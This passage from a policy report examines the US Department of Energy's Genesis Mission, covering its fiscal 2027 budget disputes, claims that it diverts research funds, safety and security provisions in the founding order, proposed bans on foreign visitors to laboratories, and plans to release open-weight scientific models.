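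Companies can also shift this kind of support quickly between programmes. NVIDIA, Amazon and Google's cloud offers to the NAIRR pilot were on pause in January, and in October the three companies pledged a combined $1.2 billion to Genesis.

### The fiscal 2027 budget in Congress

In April 2026 Trump asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the DOE's Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee Genesis. The department had created the office in late 2025. Trump also requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, which funds most of the DOE's basic research.

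The size of the proposed cut depends on the baseline. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) uses the fiscal 2026 appropriation of $8.25 billion, which makes the cut $1.11 billion, or 13%. The DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives a cut of $1.10 billion, which implies a baseline of $8.24 billion. Appropriators use a "program level" of $8.4 billion, which probably includes $150 million from outside the year's new appropriation. The comparisons below use $8.25 billion unless they name another figure.

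Official accounts also differ on where the $1.2 billion would come from. The House Science Committee's staff described it as money reallocated from the Office of Science, but the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) traced it to unspent funds from the 2021 infrastructure law. If the Research Service is right, the new office would have started on money that might not be available again, while the Office of Science took a cut to its regular budget.

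The House Appropriations Committee rejected the plan in May. Its bill gives the new office nothing and raises the Office of Science's budget by $275 million, to $8.525 billion. The committee's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) still lists Genesis among the AI efforts that the extra money would support. The committee also asked for more detail on the programme's costs and infrastructure needs, according to the AGU (2026), an association of Earth and space scientists.

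The Senate's appropriators also declined to fund the AI and quantum office. In November they released a draft that would cap Genesis spending across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million, though the department could spend less. The cap is 39% of what Trump requested for the AI and quantum office, but the two figures may not cover the same work.

Neither bill has become law. The DOE is operating at fiscal 2026 funding levels under a continuing resolution that expires at midnight on 11 December. Congress could pass a full budget or another stopgap before then. Another stopgap would keep the DOE running but would probably leave Genesis without the increase its director wants.

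Gil has been asking for that increase for months. He told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding" and that Genesis, which he called a decade-long effort, could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. He has given members of both parties demonstrations and technical help. Genesis still needs money from Congress despite the companies' pledges, because appropriations pay for most of the staff, laboratories and research grants.

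### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

When the DOE announced its new offices in late 2025, Cho reported that scientists feared the department would form them from parts of the Office of Science and leave that office with whatever research did not fit the administration's priorities.

Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, argues that Genesis began with no additional funding. He describes the first $320 million in awards as relabelled existing money. The awards included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that began in 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, a long-running fusion experiment. As he understands it, the $293 million for the 2026 competition came out of other DOE research budgets, and researchers funded from those budgets then had to compete to win it back.

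*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by IFP, a think tank that offers advice on how to make Genesis work, largely supports Lockwood's account of where the money comes from. It traces most of both sums to the DOE's regular appropriations or to funds that the laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing. But it attributes some of the money to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025, so his account may be slightly too strong.

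Gil disputes that his office is diverting research funds. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, interviewed him about the reports in November, and his reply was that science funding had risen across fields. The House Science Committee's figures for the six main research fields, in millions of dollars, allow a check:

| Field | 2025 appropriation | 2026 appropriation | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
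|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | 1,036 | 1,116 | 1,104 | 1,175 |
| Basic energy sciences | 2,588 | 2,678 | 2,146 | 2,779 |
| Biology and environment | 870 | 854 | 396 | 800 |
| Fusion | 790 | 806 | 755 | 800 |
| High energy physics | 1,225 | 1,235 | 1,120 | 1,260 |
| Nuclear physics | 826 | 866 | 791 | 870 |

Gil is mostly right about fiscal 2026. Five of the six fields received more than the year before, while funding for biology and environmental research fell about 2%. Computing gained the most, nearly 8%. High energy physics gained less than 1% and fusion about 2%, increases that inflation would have largely cancelled out.

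However, the administration did not ask for the budget increases that Gil uses to defend Genesis. It requested $7.09 billion for the DOE Office of Science, a 14% cut from the fiscal 2025 level of $8.24 billion, according to the office's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. Congress instead provided $8.4 billion, on the program-level count in the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Summary*.

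The critics' best evidence is the fiscal 2027 request, which would have cut all six fields while creating the $1.2 billion AI and quantum office. The offices under Gil would have received slightly more in total, $8.38 billion compared with $8.26 billion, but much less of it would have gone to the Office of Science. Biology and environmental research would have lost 54%. AIP reported that Earth and environmental modelling faced a 76% cut, and that the remaining work would focus on using AI and contributing to Genesis.

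Lockwood's complaint is about how the DOE spends money within each field, so the appropriations cannot settle it. A field's budget can rise while its researchers have less money for projects that do not involve AI. To show whether this has happened, the DOE would need to publish how much of each field's budget it has moved into Genesis and which projects that money would otherwise have funded.

For 2027, Congress seems likely to block the largest cuts again. The House bill would give four of the six fields more than they got in 2026, but biology and environmental research would lose $54 million.

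## What the rules and the officials say about safety and security

AI safety concerns whether models behave as intended and avoid doing harm, and security concerns who can access the machines, data and models. A laboratory can have one without the other, since a well-secured model may still give a chemist dangerous advice. The NAIRR pilot began with a call for safety research, while Trump's order on the Genesis Mission deals almost entirely with security.

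### Safety research on the NAIRR pilot

Biden promised "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in his 2023 order, and the pilot adopted the phrase. The NSF said at the launch that the pilot would initially support research on such AI, as well as uses of AI in healthcare and in environmental and infrastructure sustainability. According to MeriTalk's *NSF DoE Award 35 Projects First Round Access to NAIRR Pilot*, the pilot's first invitation to researchers was for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

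In practice the theme was loose. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists work on deepfake detection, the safety of language models and ways to train AI without exposing private data, but also projects to map permafrost damage from satellite images and to identify farm pests. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes three of the 35 projects, which aimed to build fast AI substitutes for large simulations, develop tools for climate research and advance trustworthy AI for science.

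Some of the pilot's most useful safety results came from later projects, such as the Hubble study of memorisation and the University of Louisiana at Lafayette's work on AI coding assistants. The Louisiana work concerns both safety and security because an attacker triggers the harm, but the assistant carries it out.

The pilot relied on NAIRR Secure for sensitive data. Datavant, a health data company, offered to help link patient records and medical images from two NIH-backed collections without compromising privacy. Geri Richmond, then the DOE's under secretary for science, said the department's Summit supercomputer would offer "built-in enhanced privacy and security protections". These arrangements protect the people whose data is used but do little about how a model behaves after training.

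The pilot's rules on responsible use are less extensive. None of its published review criteria covers whether a project's model could cause harm. University ethics boards mainly protect study participants rather than people who might later encounter the model.

The safety emphasis weakened after Trump revoked Biden's order, although the research continued. By January 2026 the pilot's focus areas covered most AI research, so safety projects could still apply but had no priority. Officials also changed how they described the programme. In May 2024 Sethuraman Panchanathan, then the NSF's director, said the pilot was driven by "the need to advance responsible AI research". In April 2026 an NSF representative called both the NAIRR and Genesis essential to American leadership in AI (Liu 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Panchanathan had also promoted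 the pilot as good for US competitiveness, so this argument was not entirely new.

### The security clauses in the Genesis order

Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, gives the Energy Secretary four main security tasks.

| Clause | What it covers | What the secretary must do |
|---|---|---|
| 3(b) | The Platform as a whole | Meet security requirements, including those on classification, supply chains and federal cybersecurity |
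| 3(d)(ii) | Data from other agencies, universities and companies | Plan how to add it, with cybersecurity measures that match the risk |
| 5(c)(iii) | Outside collaborators who use data, models or computers | Apply "uniform and stringent" access rules and cybersecurity standards, including compliance with classification, privacy and export controls |
| 5(c)(iv) | Everyone who wants access to Genesis resources | Set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" |

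Classification rules restrict secret information to people with the right clearance. Supply chain security means checking chips and software for hidden flaws or signs of tampering. Export controls limit the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, and under US rules, showing it to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export.

These clauses cover most of the ways an outsider could gain access, but they leave the difficult decisions to the DOE. The order does not specify what would disqualify a user or how vetting should differ between students and companies. Only the data plan has a deadline. The secretary's annual report to the president does not have to include security breaches or the number of applicants who failed the vetting.

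### Whether anyone has to test the models

Nothing in the order requires anyone to test a model or an AI agent for safety. The word "safety" does not appear in it.

This matters because the order calls for agents that automate research and for laboratory equipment that AI can direct. An agent with legitimate access to a robotic laboratory could ruin an experiment or damage equipment even if no intruder were involved. Section 3(e) comes closest to addressing this risk, but it required the secretary only to review the laboratories' robotic facilities, including the "technical and operational standards needed" for automated work. Those standards could cover safety, and the laboratories' existing rules on hazardous work still apply.

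The order also gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The centre may not have been well placed to take one on. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

The DOE has gone further than the order in at least one project, Genesis-Science-1, a model it is developing with the American company Arcee to carry out scientific computing tasks. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* sets out several controls:

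- The model will run approved tools in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect.
- The system will record the model's prompts, tool use, code changes, data and conclusions, so that other researchers can inspect them.
- People will approve decisions that involve safety, security, publication or the use of resources.
- The model will not get "blanket access" to DOE systems.

These precautions are sensible and would help with ordinary mistakes and more serious misbehaviour. Gil described the model as "answerable to the scientists who do" the laboratories' work. But the controls are plans for one model and do not bind the other teams that build AI for the Platform.

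Elsewhere the Department of Energy's language is more general. Its *Models Team Fact Sheet* promises "mission-ready models and high-assurance agents" from experts at all 17 laboratories. In engineering, "high-assurance" usually means there is strong evidence that a system will do what its designers specified. The department also says that ModCon, its Genesis team for models and data, will help researchers produce reliable and reproducible results. Reliability is part of safety, but a reliable model can still help someone do harm. A full safety policy would state which tests a model must pass before it can control equipment, and who has the power to shut it down.

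### What the officials have said

Gil talks about security mainly as competition with China. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on 8 April 2026, he asked how fast America's "strategic competitors and adversaries" were moving and named China. He also warned of "the opportunity for strategic surprise" and of developments a country might not recover from. He seems to have meant that a rival might make a decisive discovery first, not that an AI system might behave badly. Liu quoted him as saying, "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time."

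CSIS's *Can AI Accelerate Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists research security and collaboration with allies among the subjects Gil addressed that day. On 15 July, his chief of staff, Jeremy Ison, testified on research security and competition with China. In his foreword to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission University/Science Philanthropy Summit* (2026), Gil linked cooperation with universities and charities to the need to "safeguard America's energy, economic, and national security".

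He came closer to discussing safety in June, when he told Axios that the government's posture towards AI should be "much more proactive". According to Axios, he wanted Washington to shape new technologies before a crisis or a foreign competitor forced it to act. That could include safety testing, but there was no specific safety measure in the interview.

Kratsios's July 2026 report, the White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), devotes a section to Genesis. According to AIP, he argued that AI, global competition and private investment had changed science so much that the government needed to redesign how it funds research. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), issued for the mission's first anniversary on 24 November, lists the mission's purposes as faster discovery, stronger national security and technological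 leadership.

The officials were mostly speaking to people who control budgets or might join the programme, and competition with China is easier to sell to them than safety, so this emphasis doesn't show that the officials are indifferent to safety. But the order doesn't require testing, so much depends on what the DOE's leaders choose to prioritise.

### Foreign scientists in the laboratories

The Department of Energy is seeking foreign partners for Genesis, as section 5(d) of the order encourages, while Congress considers tighter limits on who can enter the laboratories. Japan became the first partner on 4 June 2026, under an agreement in which it and the United States each committed $500 million.

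*DOE, Japan Launch $1B Partnership Under Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes 11 joint teams from 12 DOE laboratories and 12 Japanese institutions. The teams will work on subjects including fusion, quantum computing, biotechnology and automated laboratories, and will have access to DOE supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku.

The following month, the House passed a defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 that would keep certain foreign nationals out of the non-public areas of every DOE laboratory. The details appear to come from *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Scott, 2026), which Austin Scott, a Georgia Republican, submitted on 22 June. The amendment covers visitors from "countries of concern", which Congress listed in the previous year's defence act and which include China. It exempts permanent US residents and employees of the DOE and of the contractors that run the laboratories.

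A laboratory that admitted one such visitor would lose its DOE funding for fiscal 2027, and the amendment as submitted contains no waiver. The penalty applies only to physical entry, so a researcher who logged in to a laboratory's supercomputer from elsewhere would not trigger it. The amendment would therefore do little to control access to computing, which is most of what Genesis offers.

Supporters of a flat ban can cite a precedent in the 2026 defence act, which the Washington Times (2025) reported already restricted access to sensitive DOE facilities for nationals of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. A flat ban is also reasonable on security grounds, because visitors can see equipment and hear conversations that no password protects, and a single rule leaves less to the judgement of 17 laboratories.

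The case against the ban is that nationality is a crude test of risk. The Genesis order already requires individual vetting, which could exclude a dangerous visitor from any country and admit a harmless one. Scientists already publish much of the laboratories' work in fields such as particle physics. The ban might also put off researchers the United States wants to attract. Eric Yu, an AI researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Liu that many professors with a Chinese background rely on NSF funding because its terms are more neutral. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that some scientists already see other funders as less welcoming.

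The bill could complicate the partnership even though it would not stop Japanese scientists from visiting. A Chinese physicist employed by the University of Tokyo, for example, would be barred even if both governments had vetted her. The joint team would have to leave her out of its laboratory visits or do that part of the work in Japan. Vetting visitors individually and closing a short list of places to particular nationals would probably protect the laboratories with less disruption to joint research.

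The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212. E&E News' *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* attributed most of the Democratic opposition to military spending above $1 trillion during the conflict with Iran, though some conservative amendments also reduced support for the bill. The narrow margin therefore does not show that the House was closely divided on the laboratory ban. The Senate has a separate version, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee sent to the full chamber on 15 June. Congress was aiming for a compromise by the end of the year. The ban will take effect only if it survives those negotiations and the president signs the final bill.

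### Models that anyone can download

The DOE's plan for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, raises a harder problem. Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) announced the first of these models on 22 July. Arcee has secured the computing power and will train the model, while laboratory scientists help develop and evaluate it. On 7 August the Department of Energy (2026) invited companies, universities and other institutions to contribute to a class of such models.

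Genesis also has a second supplier. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that Reflection AI, another American developer of open-weight models, would provide models to the national laboratories.

The DOE favours open weights for practical reasons. A laboratory can run the model on its own computers, adapt it to a specialised field and keep the same version for years, which helps other scientists reproduce a result. It does not depend on a company that might change or withdraw the model. The DOE also wants more American open-weight models. Mark McQuade, Arcee's chief executive, said that "a country cannot lead in AI if everything it leads in is closed". He has a commercial interest in the argument, but it has some independent support. Free models would help spread AI through the economy, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University,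 told Liu that AI competition was a long race to do that.

However, most of these benefits do not require publication. The DOE could run a model on its own machines and keep old versions without publishing the parameters. Publication adds wider use and outside scrutiny, and those are the benefits to weigh against the risks.

The main risk is that nobody can recall a model after its release. The Department of Energy's sandbox, records and human approvals will apply when the laboratories use Genesis-Science-1, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. The department acknowledges that open-weight models still need such controls, and it makes each institution responsible for its own. This works for a university with competent computing staff but offers no protection against someone who wants to misuse the model. The arrangement is also in some tension with the Genesis order,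 which requires strict vetting of outsiders who use the mission's models.

The risk depends on what the DOE's contribution adds. Arcee has already released a model with 400 billion parameters, so the general abilities of a similar model would give an attacker little new. The initial subjects for Genesis-Science-1, such as updating old scientific code and running simulations, do not look especially dangerous. But the wider initiative also covers biology, where expert data and worked examples from laboratories could make a model more useful to someone trying to develop a pathogen.

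The DOE screens what goes into the models by putting each proposed contribution through five reviews: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness for expert evaluation, technical integration and final selection (Department of Energy, 2026). Applicants send only descriptions at first and specify how the DOE may handle their material. The rights and handling review could catch data that should stay private. None of the five reviews assesses what the finished model might help someone do.

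The strongest compromise would be to test each finished model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, and to keep it inside the laboratories if it failed. FedScoop reported in August that Genesis-Science-1 was under development, so there was still time to do this. The first deadlines for contributions passed that month, and *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the department planned to open new rounds about every three months. Each round could bring in more specialised material, so the DOE would need to repeat the tests for every new version.
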